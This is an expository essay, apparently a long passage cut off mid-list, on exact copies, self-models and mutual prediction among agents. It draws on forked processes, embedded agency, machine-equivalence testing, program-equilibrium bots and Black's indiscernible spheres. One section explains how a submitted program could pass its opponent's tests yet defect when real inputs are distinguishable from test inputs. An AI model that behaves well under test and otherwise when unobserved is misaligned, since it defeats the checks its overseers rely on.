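# Copies and mutual understanding among agents that model themselves

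## What counts as a copy, and what counts as understanding

An agent, in the broad sense used in philosophy and computer science, is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person, a chess program or a robot. Many agents also use a model of the world to predict what will happen. Because the agent is part of the world, a good enough model has to include the agent itself, and it may have to include other agents that work in just the same way. Computer scientists, physicists, logicians and philosophers have all asked two questions about pairs of such agents, mostly without reading one another's work. The first is when anyone can tell the two agents apart, and when one is an exact copy of the other. The second is how much each agent can understand about the other, given the model it has.

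Ordinary computers routinely produce such pairs. On Linux, when a running program (a "process") calls a function named fork, the operating system duplicates the process. According to the Linux manual's *fork(2)* page, the old process, or parent, and the new one, or child, run in separate memory spaces that have the same content at the moment of copying. The page describes the child as "an exact duplicate" of the parent, then lists more than a dozen exceptions. For instance, the child gets its own ID number, and its count of processor time starts at zero.

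Suppose an operator now asks each process which of the two it is and what the other will do next. Normally both questions are easy. The fork call returns 0 in the child and the child's ID number in the parent, and the sample program on the manual page uses this value to choose which path each process takes. The child prints "Child exiting." and stops, while the parent prints the child's ID number and then "Parent exiting." Each process holds the whole program, including both paths, so it could work out what the other is about to print.

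A programmer can also throw the returned number away. Then the two processes carry on with the same memory and instructions, and they give the same answer to the operator's first question. If that answer is "the parent", one of them is wrong. Recording the program's ID number, say 4100, before the fork doesn't help, because both processes then have 4100 on record as their own. In the child this record is false, and nothing else in its memory shows that, though it can still check with the operating system. But the operator's second question becomes easier, because each process can predict the other from what it does itself, as long as both receive the same inputs.

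### Agents inside the world they model

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and because he is not in the game, he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. An embedded agent, like Emmy, is part of the world that it models and acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same sort of stuff, and has no sharp line between the world's influence on it and its influence on the world. Copies make this line even harder to draw. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a world sufficiently larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is unclear which events count as this agent's outputs.

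An agent's self-model is the part of its model that represents the agent itself. A delivery robot's self-model might consist of a position on a street map, a battery level and a list of planned stops. This leaves out nearly everything about the robot, and Demski and Garrabrant argue that some omission is unavoidable. A model of the world in every detail would include every detail of the agent, so the self-model alone would have to be as big as the agent, with the rest of the world still to fit in. For example, if an agent has a thousand bits of memory, a complete record of its world would need an entry for each of those bits and at least one more for something outside the agent. If the entries can vary independently, they can't all fit in a thousand bits.

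The argument is easy to overstate, because a program can contain its own complete source code. Demski and Garrabrant use this trick, called quining, in a toy problem where an agent and its world each refer to the other's code. But source code is usually much smaller than the full state of the machine running it, which includes everything in memory at a given instant. An agent may also be able to look up any part of itself on demand without ever holding all the parts in view together. Demski and Garrabrant also allow that a small agent might have a correct model of its world, consisting of the true physics and the initial conditions, which could be brief to write down, and still be able to work out the consequences only very approximately.

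There is another obstacle besides size. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, knowing that the builders will see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. A bigger sheet of paper would not help, because the map affects the road it depicts. An embedded agent's model can likewise affect the world it describes, since the agent acts on the model's predictions.

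### Grades of sameness

Philosophers distinguish two senses in which the parent and the child could be the same. Qualitative identity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity* explains, means sharing properties, and it comes in degrees. Two poodles have more of it than a poodle and a Great Dane. Numerical identity is the relation that each thing has only to itself. To show that the parent and the child are numerically distinct, it is enough to find one thing that is true of the parent and false of the child, such as having the ID number 4100. Inferring that they are one thing from a failure to find a difference is much less safe, because there may be two things whose differences the observer couldn't detect.

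A related distinction, which goes back to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, is between types and tokens. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* gives the example of a note to his daughter that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count types and four if we count tokens. Similarly, after a fork there is one program (a type) and two processes running it (tokens). "Will it finish by noon?" could be about the program or one of the processes, and the answers can differ if one process gets stuck.

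Copies are always distinct tokens. What remains open is how much they have in common, and four grades are worth separating.

1. Same behaviour. Two agents are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. Two programs for alphabetising lists can always return the same list although one swaps neighbouring names and the other merges short lists into longer ones.
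2. Same program. Two phones run the same chess program, but one is on the third move of a game and the other on the thirtieth.
3. Same program and same internal state. A numerically distinct agent that matches to this degree is an exact copy. Someone freezes a running chess program, down to the last bit of memory, and restarts one copy in Oslo and another in Lima.
4. Same surroundings as well. Two exact copies run in two sealed rooms with the same furniture and the same signals arriving by cable, and there are still two of them.

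The grades are in order only if we count all the inputs since each program first started, including any random numbers it draws. Otherwise, the two phones would seem to fail the first grade even though they share a program, because two players who ask for a move right now will get different moves.

Whether two agents are exact copies also depends on where the agent stops and its surroundings start. The operating system keeps a process's ID number in its own tables, outside the memory that the process works with. Parent and child can be called exact copies, for an instant, only if that number counts as part of the surroundings and not as part of the process's state. Demski and Garrabrant face the same choice in decision theory. They imagine two robots like Emmy, with the same source code and the same past experiences, and ask whether the first should act as though her decisions control both.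 They answer that it depends on how one draws the boundary around "yourself".

Exact copies also tend to diverge. According to the Linux manual, when a process forks, the parent and child share their position in any file that was already open. If one of them reads a line, the position moves forward for both, and the other will get the next line. Sharing a single source can therefore leave two exact copies with different memories. They remain copies only if each gets its own supply of the same inputs.

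### Told apart by whom, and how

Two agents are distinguishable if a stated tester can carry out some test that tells them apart. Calling them distinguishable is not a definite claim until the tester and the tests are specified. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on identity gives the example of a theory whose vocabulary cannot separate people who earn the same. In that theory, any two people with equal incomes are indiscernible. A richer vocabulary separates them, even though nothing about the people has changed.

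An outsider usually has the most evidence for telling copies apart. A system administrator who lists the running processes sees two entries with two numbers, whereas a user who reads only what the processes print may see the same text twice. The two alphabetising programs give identical lists, but a user could easily tell them apart by timing them on a very long list of names. *Fair Testing*, a paper on how to compare interacting machines, reports that two decades of research have shown there is no single canonical notion of observable behaviour, and that different ways of making "observable" precise yield different notions of equivalence. In *The Linear Time -- Branching Time Spectrum I*, Van Glabbeek sorts the proposed notions of equivalence for one broad class of processes, finds fifteen distinct ones, and motivates several of them with imagined experiments in which a tester pushes buttons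 on a machine.

A textbook example shows how two of these notions differ. Two drinks machines each take a coin and then serve tea or coffee. The first lets the customer choose, while the second makes a hidden choice as the coin drops and unlocks only one button. Both have the same set of possible sales records, coin then tea and coin then coffee, so an accountant who sees only the records can never tell which machine is which, but a customer who wants tea and finds the button locked can.

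A copy is worse placed than the administrator to test its twin. If the two are in the same state and receive the same inputs, each sends the other the same challenge and gets the same reply. The exchange therefore reveals no difference between them, and neither copy can use it to tell which of the two it is.

The remaining option is for the agent to test itself, which raises a different problem. An agent could have a full description of both processes and still not know which one fits it. It would lack a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library, who reads his own biography and a detailed account of the building without learning that he is Lingens or that he is in that library.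 The child process with the number 4100 in its memory is arguably worse off than Lingens, because it has a false answer about which process it is rather than no answer.

So the administrator may be able to tell the two processes apart when the user cannot, and the processes themselves may be unable to do so until one of them looks up its number.

### What it is to understand another agent

"Understanding" covers at least three different abilities. One is predicting correctly what the system will do. The forked processes with the discarded return value can do this about as well as anything could, without any insight, because they are alike. Prediction by calculation is less reliable. Demski and Garrabrant note that if two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, the result is an infinite loop, because each program includes running the other. This happens even if each agent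 has the other's complete source code.

A second ability is posing questions about the system, which is separate from answering them correctly. A thermostat that registers only whether the room is above twenty degrees can determine that, but it has no setting that would make its reading about the humidity or about whether the room is above twenty-five. A person with no instruments can wonder about both. An embedded agent's physical makeup determines which questions it can pose, since some arrangement of its parts must represent each question.

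The third is translation, which means finding a counterpart among one's own concepts for each of the other system's concepts. Demski and Garrabrant discuss this problem within a single agent, which may have one model of the world in terms of tables and chairs and another in terms of atoms. The concepts in the two models may not correspond, and the models may contradict each other. The worst case is what they call an ontological crisis, in which something the agent cares about has no counterpart in its better model. Two agents that learned about the world separately can face the same mismatch, with no one able to revise both models.

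An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, one chess program might score positions partly by how safe the king is, while another computes only the chances of winning. The second could predict every move of the first by running it as a subroutine, yet might have no quantity in its own workings that corresponds to king safety. Exact copies can translate easily but still fail to predict each other. Every concept in one has a counterpart at the same place in the other's memory, but if each copy must simulate the other before moving, neither simulation will finish and neither copy will move.

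## Two game players told apart by tests or by reading their programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) gives the traditional payoffs: if both cooperate, they get 3 each; if both defect, they get 1 each; and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

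Over many rounds, a player can respond to its partner's earlier moves, and two well-known strategies do this in almost the same way. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's previous move. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but it defects forever once its partner has defected.

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger can each be written as a machine with two states, a friendly one in which it cooperates and a hostile one in which it defects. Both start in the friendly state and switch to the hostile one when the partner defects. They differ only in that tit-for-tat returns to the friendly state when its partner cooperates, while grim trigger stays hostile.

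A partner who always cooperates can't tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because neither machine ever leaves its cooperative state. A partner who always defects can't tell them apart either, since both cooperate in the first round and defect in every later one. To distinguish them, the partner has to defect and then cooperate. In the round after that, tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects.

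### Moore's experiments on sealed machines

Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956) asks what an experimenter can learn about a machine in a sealed box by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. The output of Moore's machines, like that of the two players, depends only on the current state. Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. Two machines with fixed starting states are behaviourally equivalent if those states are equivalent.

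Nobody can try every sequence, but a simple procedure makes this unnecessary. It pools the states of both machines and puts those with the same output in the same class. If some input sends two members of a class into different classes, the procedure separates them. It repeats this step until no class splits. Any states still together are equivalent.

For the two players, the first sorting puts the two friendly states in one class and the two hostile states in another. The hostile class then splits, because when the partner cooperates, tit-for-tat becomes friendly and grim trigger stays hostile. The friendly class splits next, because a defection sends its two members to the two hostile states, which are now in separate classes. Reversing the order of the splits gives the test, which is to defect and then cooperate.

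The procedure also limits how long a test has to be. Suppose the pool has n states and they don't all show the same output. The first sorting gives at least two classes, each later round of splitting adds at least one, and there can't be more than n classes. So there are at most n − 2 later rounds, each of which lengthens the test by one input. Moore's bound is usually given as n − 1, which is correct if we count outputs, because the machine shows one output before it receives any input. The two players have four states between them, so a test needs at most two inputs and three outputs, and telling these players apart takes that many.

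Even if every pair of a machine's states can be told apart by some experiment, there may be no single experiment that reveals which state the machine is in. Moore proved this with a four-state machine, shown here with two buttons and a lamp instead of his zeros and ones.

| State | Lamp | After button A | After button B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | goes to 4 | goes to 3 |
| 2 | off | goes to 1 | goes to 3 |
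| 3 | off | goes to 4 | goes to 4 |
| 4 | on | goes to 2 | goes to 2 |

Only state 4 has its lamp on, so it can be identified without a test. Button A separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, and button B separates state 3 from states 1 and 2, so there is a test for every pair. But suppose the lamp is off, and the experimenter has the full table and doesn't know which state the machine is in. Pressing A first sends states 1 and 3 both to state 4, and no later test can show which one the machine started in. Pressing B first merges states 1 and 2 in the same way. Either first press may therefore make it impossible to identify the starting state, even though the other button would have separated the two states it merged.

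An exact copy of the machine solves the problem. Moore also considered experiments on several copies that all start in the same state. With two copies, the experimenter presses A on the first and B on the second. If the machines started in state 1, only the first one's lamp lights up. If they started in state 2, neither lamp lights up, and if they started in state 3, both do.

This assumes that the experimenter already has the table. Moore showed that an experimenter who knows nothing about the machine can never identify it for certain. For any machine and any finite experiment, a different machine would give the same results, though a further experiment could tell the two apart. A player could follow tit-for-tat for a thousand rounds and then defect forever, and no shorter test would distinguish it from real tit-for-tat. Knowing a limit on the number of states would help, because counting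 to a thousand takes far more states than the two tit-for-tat needs.

### When the players are arbitrary programs

A program that can keep using more memory has no such limit. Rice's theorem, which the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no general procedure can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Some programs compute the same thing as a chosen program and others don't, so no procedure can decide equivalence for all programs.

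No general test can tell whether two players are equivalent. For any program P, we can build a player that runs the first n steps of P in round n, then cooperates if P is still running and defects if it has finished. This player always moves in a finite time. If P never finishes, the player is equivalent to one that always cooperates, but if P does finish, the player eventually defects and the two are not equivalent. A general test of equivalence would therefore tell us whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

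If two players always answer but behave differently on some sequence of inputs, a tester who works through every finite sequence will eventually find a difference. If they are equivalent, the search never ends, so it never confirms that they are. Proofs can still establish equivalence in particular cases, such as two simple versions of tit-for-tat written in different programming languages.

Moore's procedure applies in principle to real computers, because their memories are finite. But a thousand bits of memory allow 2^1000 states, a 302-digit number and far too many to sort into classes.

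### Identical as far as one partner is concerned

A difference between two agents may not matter much if no partner ever brings it out. *Agent Spaces* (Raisbeck, Allen and Lee, 2021) builds this idea into a definition of identical agents for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent interacts with a process to generate a path, which is the whole sequence of situations and actions. Two agents are identical if the paths on which they would act differently have probability zero when the first agent is in control. The definition ignores how the agents are built and how they would respond to situations that never come up.

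For the two players, the process is the partner. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger are identical in this sense with a partner who always cooperates or one who always defects. They differ with a partner who tosses a coin each round, because a defection followed by a cooperation is certain to occur eventually.

The definition considers only the first agent's paths, and Raisbeck and colleagues prove that this is enough. Both agents face the same distribution of opening situations. If they never differ in those situations, they produce the same distribution of second situations, and so on through the game, so the second agent has the same paths as the first.

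This gives a yes-or-no answer, which doesn't show how much the partner matters. Suppose the partner cooperates but has a 1% chance of defecting by mistake in each round. The two players act differently in a given round if the partner cooperated in the previous round but defected at some point before that. The probability of this is 0.99 × (1 − 0.99^8), or about 8%, in round 10 and about 62% in round 100. Raisbeck and colleagues also define a distance between agents, which adds up such disagreements over a path and gives later ones less weight. The distance between the two players would be nearly the same with a partner who defects by mistake once in a million rounds as with one who never does, even though the yes-or-no answers are opposite.

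The distance between two players also depends on whose path we use to compare them. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger would both cooperate with it forever, so they count as identical on their own paths. Now suppose a third player defects in the first round and cooperates from then on. The partner retaliates in round 2 and cooperates again in round 3. In the third player's place in round 4, tit-for-tat would cooperate, but grim trigger would defect because the partner defected in round 2.

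The reverse can also happen. Suppose both players are changed only so that they always defect in round 1. On the path of a player who always cooperates with the same partner, the two would make identical choices, defecting in the first round and cooperating afterwards. But when they play for themselves, the opening defection provokes the partner, and by round 4 one of the two cooperates while the other defects.

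### Players who toss coins

So far both players have followed fixed rules. If players use their own random numbers, a single difference in behaviour no longer shows that their programs differ. Two copies of a player that cooperates half the time, each with its own supply of random numbers, will make different moves in about half the rounds. A tester has to compare how often each player makes each move.

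Suppose a box contains one of two players, which cooperate in each round with probability 0.50 or 0.55, and each round is independent of the others. The tester wants at most a 5% chance of error whichever player it is. With n rounds, the observed share of cooperation varies around the true rate with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.5000/√n for the first player and 0.4975/√n for the second. For a 5% chance of error on one side, the dividing line has to be 1.645 standard deviations from each rate. The two margins must therefore fit into the gap of 0.05:

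1.645 × (0.5000 + 0.4975) / √n = 0.05

This gives √n ≈ 32.8 and n ≈ 1,077, so the test takes about 1,080 rounds. The tester concludes that the player is the second one if it cooperated in more than roughly 52.5% of rounds. A tester who uses Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s, and so can stop as soon as the evidence favors one player strongly enough, needs about 530 rounds on average.

The number of rounds needed to tell two rates apart roughly quadruples each time the difference between them halves. Telling 0.50 from 0.525 takes about 4,300 rounds. No finite number of rounds can show that two rates are exactly equal, so the tester can only conclude that any difference is probably smaller than some amount.

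### Programs that read each other

A tester who can read the players' programs doesn't need to infer everything from their moves. Game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two people each submit a program to play one round for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs where no player can do better by changing only their own.

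Comparing source code is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. The program can reconstruct its own code by quining. Two such programs earn 3 each, while a player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces this idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and to Moshe Tennenholtz's "Program equilibrium" (2004).

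Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call the program CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It treats another program as the same only if their texts match exactly. Suppose two programmers both submit it, but one adds a comment, a note for human readers that the computer skips. The two texts now differ, so both programs defect and each gets 1 instead of 3.

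The two programs behave differently, so CliqueBot is not overlooking an equivalence when it treats them as different. Given the text without the comment, the original cooperates and the commented version defects, because each compares the other program's text with its own. A comment normally has no effect on what a program does, but this one does because the program reads itself.

The second programmer could avoid this by storing the original text inside the program and comparing the opponent with that. The two programs then give the same output for every input, but the second programmer does worse. The commented program cooperates because the original matches its stored text, while the original defects because the commented program doesn't match. The second programmer gets 0 and the first gets 5.

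Stripping out comments and blank spaces before comparing would deal with this case. But the comparison would still fail if two instructions were swapped whose order doesn't matter, and by Rice's theorem no program can recognise every text that behaves the same way. Kovarik and colleagues note that matching texts requires exceptionally careful coordination on the exact program to use.

### Proof and simulation in place of matching

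A program only has to establish that its opponent will cooperate, not that it is a copy. Bárász and colleagues (2014), and later Critch and colleagues (2022), studied programs that look for a proof of this. Duclaux and colleagues describe one called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a given length for one showing that the opponent cooperates with it, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

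What happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself is less obvious. Each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, and the other is waiting for the same proof. This looks like an endless regress that should finish in mutual defection. Critch and colleagues showed that the two programs cooperate if the limit on proof length is large enough. The argument concerns the claim "DupocBot cooperates with a copy of itself":

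1. If a short enough proof of the claim exists, both searches find it, both programs cooperate, and the claim is true.
2. The proof system can work this out from the program's text, so it can prove that if the claim has a short proof, then it is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system able to prove such a conditional about a claim can also prove the claim itself.
4. So a proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

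Löb's original theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but the version for programs needs one, so the result holds only when DupocBot can search through sufficiently long proofs.

DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which shows that it does not need its opponent to be a copy. It and CliqueBot defect against each other, though each would cooperate with a copy of itself. CliqueBot defects because DupocBot's text differs from its own, and DupocBot defects because there is no proof that CliqueBot will cooperate.

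Swapping the two actions throughout DupocBot's text gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two play each other. Their proof system treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping them in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. A program and its swapped version therefore always make opposite moves against each other. Since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. The symmetry also means that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other whenever two copies of DupocBot cooperate, even though CupodBot cooperates by default.

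Searching for proofs is slow, and it works only if the search can find a proof of how the other program will behave. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of the opponent's code. A language model can recognise what a differently worded program does without a formal deduction. But it may also misread the program, in which case DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds.

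Caspar Oesterheld's remedy, published in 2019, is to run the other program. The simplest version simulates how the opponent would respond to it, then makes the same move. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, the loop that Demski and Garrabrant describe. Oesterheld therefore adds an initial instruction to cooperate, with some small probability, without simulating anything.

If this probability is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 program runs on average. When the program meets a copy, the innermost run cooperates, and each run above it responds by cooperating too. A program that always defects gains little, because its opponent cooperates only 5% of the time. It earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, while a copy earns 3. Neither player has to recognise the other's text, so adding a comment to a program makes no difference.

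### Seeing only part of the other program

All these programs need the opponent's complete source code. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about their opponent, such as its answers to a set of test questions. They say that a player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player likes, whatever program it might have submitted and whatever information it might receive. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the stable outcomes in which each submits a single program are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means mutual defection.

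An opponent can only reward or punish what it can see. A player could make a program look cooperative but replace its final move with a defection, and the opponent would go on cooperating. Similarly, if the opponent has tested a program only on certain inputs, the program can do anything on the others. Moore's experimenter had the same problem with unfamiliar machines, but here a player has a reason to design a program that passes the test. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters such behaviour only if programs can't distinguish test inputs from those in the actual game.

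Partial information about each other's programs can be enough for players to cooperate, if it is the right information. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) analyses players who each see only a single noisy measure of how different their programs are. In its version of the game, cooperating gives the other player 3 points and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player submits a threshold and cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than it. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

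For example, if the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.75, both players see a difference of 0.25 plus noise. The first cooperates with probability 0.25 and the second with probability 0.5. If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both players always cooperate.

A player might then try lowering its threshold to 0.9. With a gap of 0.1 between the thresholds, the player cooperates with probability 0.8, and its opponent, whose threshold is still 1, with probability 0.9. The player's expected payoff falls from 3 to 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9. It gains 0.2 points by defecting more often, but loses 0.3 because the change also makes it less similar to its opponent, which therefore cooperates less. If cooperation gave the other player only 2 points, the gain and the loss would cancel out.

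Unlike CliqueBot, this arrangement tolerates small differences, but it has other equilibria. Any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is stable, including 0.4, at which two exact copies cooperate only 40% of the time. Any pair of thresholds at or below 0 is also stable, and both players then always defect.

Which outcomes are stable also depends on how the difference between the players is measured. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that, with a suitable measure, any outcome can be stable if it gives both players at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. The proof needs only a signal of 0 or 1 that reports whether both players have submitted the expected programs. This is close to CliqueBot's comparison, except that someone else carries it out. The more interesting result is that a plain numerical measure of difference, not designed around a particular pair of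 programs, can also sustain cooperation.

Learning to use such a score is harder. In the paper's experiments, programs that started with random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. Programs first trained to cooperate with copies and defect against randomly generated opponents reached partial cooperation.

### Players who may be inside a simulation

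In Oesterheld's scheme each program runs its own simulation of the other. Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that simulates the whole game and shows the simulation to both players before they choose. Only the real players' moves affect the payoffs, and all the players, real or simulated, care only about those payoffs.

With only one simulation, defecting is still the better choice. The simulated players have no device, whereas the real players have just watched a simulation, so the real players know that they are real, and nobody will react to their moves.

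Kovarik and colleagues therefore give a device to the simulated players too, and to the players inside each further simulation. Each time a device is about to run a simulation, there is a small chance, say 1%, that it fails to start. Eventually one fails, and the two players at that level have to move without having watched a simulation. The players one level up see those moves and then make their own, and this repeats at each level up to the real players.

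A player who has just watched seven nested simulations knows what is below it, but not whether it is real or inside a simulation that other players are watching. Let p be the probability that a device goes ahead with a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues show that the player should assign probability pⁿ(1 − p) to being n levels below reality. With p = 0.99, the probability of being real is just 1%, whether the player has seen seven simulations or seventy.

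Philosophers disagree about how to assign self-locating probabilities when someone can't tell several of their own situations apart, but most of the proposed rules agree in this case. Whenever a player has to choose, it knows how many simulations it has watched, and that number is different at each level of the same run.

Grim trigger now works in a game where the real players move only once. Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in one of the simulations below. With the traditional payoffs, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if it is real. If it is simulated, the opponent at every level above sees the defection and defects too, so the real player gets at most 1 instead of 3. With p = 0.99, the expected gain from defecting is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 and the expected loss is at least 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. For these payoffs, cooperation is stable whenever p is at least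 one half.

The same condition applies to grim trigger in an ordinary repeated game that continues after each round with probability p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two games are equivalent in general, with the deepest simulation corresponding to the first round and reality to the last. Only the last round counts in the simulation game, but the players don't know which round is last, and the chance that a given round is the last matches the weight that round would have in the repeated game. The simulation game therefore has all the stable outcomes of the repeated game, including mutual defection and outcomes in which one player extorts the other.

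This depends on the players' ignorance. Suppose the device never runs more than ten nested simulations. A player who has watched ten knows it is real, so it defects. A player who has watched nine is either real or observed by players who will defect whatever it does, so it has no reason to cooperate either. The same reasoning applies to a player who has watched eight, and so on down to zero, just as cooperation unravels in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known final round.

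Any other clue that distinguishes reality from a simulation would have a similar effect. Kovarik and colleagues think that whether such clues can be kept out depends on the task. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob want to coordinate their donations to a charity, and each gives a trusted third party a program that receives a list of earlier donations and returns an amount. If the third party's computer is secure, neither program can tell whether the amount it returns will really be donated. Hiding this would be much harder if the programs had to make the payments themselves from their owners' online bank accounts, because the simulation would then need a convincing replica of the bank.

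## Identical spheres and identical computers in a ring

Players inside a nested simulation may not know whether they are real, but someone watching from outside can point to the real ones. In *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, the philosopher Max Black (1952) describes a universe with no outside observer. It contains only two spheres of pure iron, two miles apart, each a mile across and with the same temperature and colour. Black uses them to argue against a principle, going back to Leibniz, that no two things can share all their properties. If such a universe is possible, the principle is false.

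If "being this very sphere" counts as a property, any two things differ in some property, and the principle is true but trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Identity of Indiscernibles* (2025) explains that most philosophers avoid this by considering only pure properties, which don't mention any particular object. For example, being next to a tower is pure, but being next to the Eiffel Tower isn't. The version usually associated with Leibniz is stronger, requiring any two things to differ in what they are like in themselves, apart from their relations to other things. If someone offered two drops of water as a counterexample, Leibniz could reply that the drops may differ too slightly for us to notice. That reply doesn't work against Black, who stipulates that his spheres are exactly alike. Their relations match too, since each is two miles from a sphere just like itself.

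Black's paper is a dialogue between A, who defends the principle, and B, who attacks it. When A tries to talk about one of the spheres, B asks which one. A complains that this is like asking "Which?" when told to take any book off the shelf. But B knows how to take a book off a shelf and has no way to pick out one of the spheres. B says that to name a spider in the garden, you have to catch it or find a description that fits only that spider, and just thinking of a spider isn't enough. A visitor could see one sphere on the left and call it Castor, but then the universe would also contain the visitor, and the spheres would differ in their relations to the visitor.

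A also argues that the spheres must differ because they are in different places. B replies that in this universe the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them, so A would first have to show in some other way that there are two spheres. B's reply assumes that places don't exist independently of the things in them. Someone who thinks they do can say that each sphere has its own place, but the two places are as alike as the spheres.

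A's most persistent complaint is that no test could reveal two things that are alike in every respect, so it is meaningless to suppose that there are two. B answers that we can sometimes count things without telling them apart. Two similar magnetic poles close together produce a field that shows there are two, even if nobody can examine either separately. Similarly, a meter on a shared power cable could show that two identical computers are running without showing which is which.

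Calosi and Varzi's *Back to Black* continues the dialogue with a newer defence of the principle, in which A claims that Black's universe contains a single sphere in two places at once. B objects that A can't distinguish this universe from one with a single sphere in a single place, and so is only denying that there could be two indiscernible things. The dispute is unresolved. Katherine Hawley's *Identity and Indiscernibility* (2009) calls counterexamples like Black's notoriously inconclusive, but argues that no reply to them is entirely satisfactory.

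### Three ways to be discernible

The philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished three grades of discernibility, which *Physics and Leibniz's Principles* (Saunders 2003) applies to the spheres. Two things are absolutely discernible if some description with one blank, such as "... weighs a kilogram", is true of one and false of the other. Two things that fail this test are relatively discernible if some description with two blanks is true of them in only one order. Saunders' example is two moments in a universe where nothing ever happens. The moments are exactly alike, but only one is earlier than the other.

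The spheres fail both tests, but they are weakly discernible, which means that some relation holds between them that neither has to itself. Each sphere is two miles from the other, and neither is two miles from itself. Saunders agrees that Black's example refutes the older versions of the principle, but argues that it is consistent with a version that requires only weak discernibility. He also gives the example of two electrons in a joint state where they have the same mass, charge and position probabilities, but always have opposite spins. No electron has a spin opposite to its own, so the two are weakly discernible. Photons can fail even this test, and Saunders concludes that the number of identical photons is a measure of how strongly a field is excited, not a count of separate things.

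Unless we restrict which relations count, weak discernibility is as trivial as "being this very sphere", because any two things are numerically different from each other and nothing is numerically different from itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Distance seems better because it doesn't mention identity, but critics object that there can be a distance between two spheres only if there are already two spheres, so the distance can't be what makes them two. 横路 (2018) calls this the presupposition problem in *「同一性」の諸相*. In a universe so small that a straight line returns to its starting point after two miles, a single sphere would be two miles from itself. To rule this out, we have to know that the line ends at a different sphere.

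The objection succeeds if distance is supposed to explain why there are two spheres. But Saunders sees nothing wrong with taking identity as basic in general, and proposes weak discernibility only as a rule for deciding how many objects a physical theory describes, given the relations in the theory. Used this way, the rule isn't circular. It still doesn't help anyone tell the spheres apart, because any description that fits one also fits the other.

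An observer would normally break the tie by having one sphere on the left and the other on the right. Saunders notes that this may fail if the observer also has an exact duplicate elsewhere. Black's B had already imagined such a universe, in which everything on one side of an invisible plane has a counterpart on the other, and Napoleon surrenders in two places at once. A objects that one Napoleon would have his heart on the left and the other on the right. B then places each counterpart at an equal distance on the opposite side of a central point, and wrongly claims that counterparts would now have the same handedness. Reversing all three dimensions through a point swaps left and right just as a mirror does. B could have used a universe that looks the same after half a turn around an axis. Both Napoleons would then have their hearts on the same side, and they would be exact copies in matching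 surroundings. A suggests that the inhabitants of a duplicated universe would never believe in a second Napoleon, and would conclude that space loops back on itself.

### Choosing a leader

Computer scientists have a practical version of this problem. Suppose several identical computers form a ring, and each can send messages to its neighbours. They have no ID numbers, run the same program and start in the same state. They must choose a leader, so that exactly one declares itself the leader and the others declare that they are not. In 1980, Dana Angluin showed that this is impossible if the computers are deterministic, that is, if their state and the messages they receive determine what they do next.

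The lecture notes *Leader Election* give a short proof for computers that work in rounds:

1. Before the first round, all the computers are in the same state.
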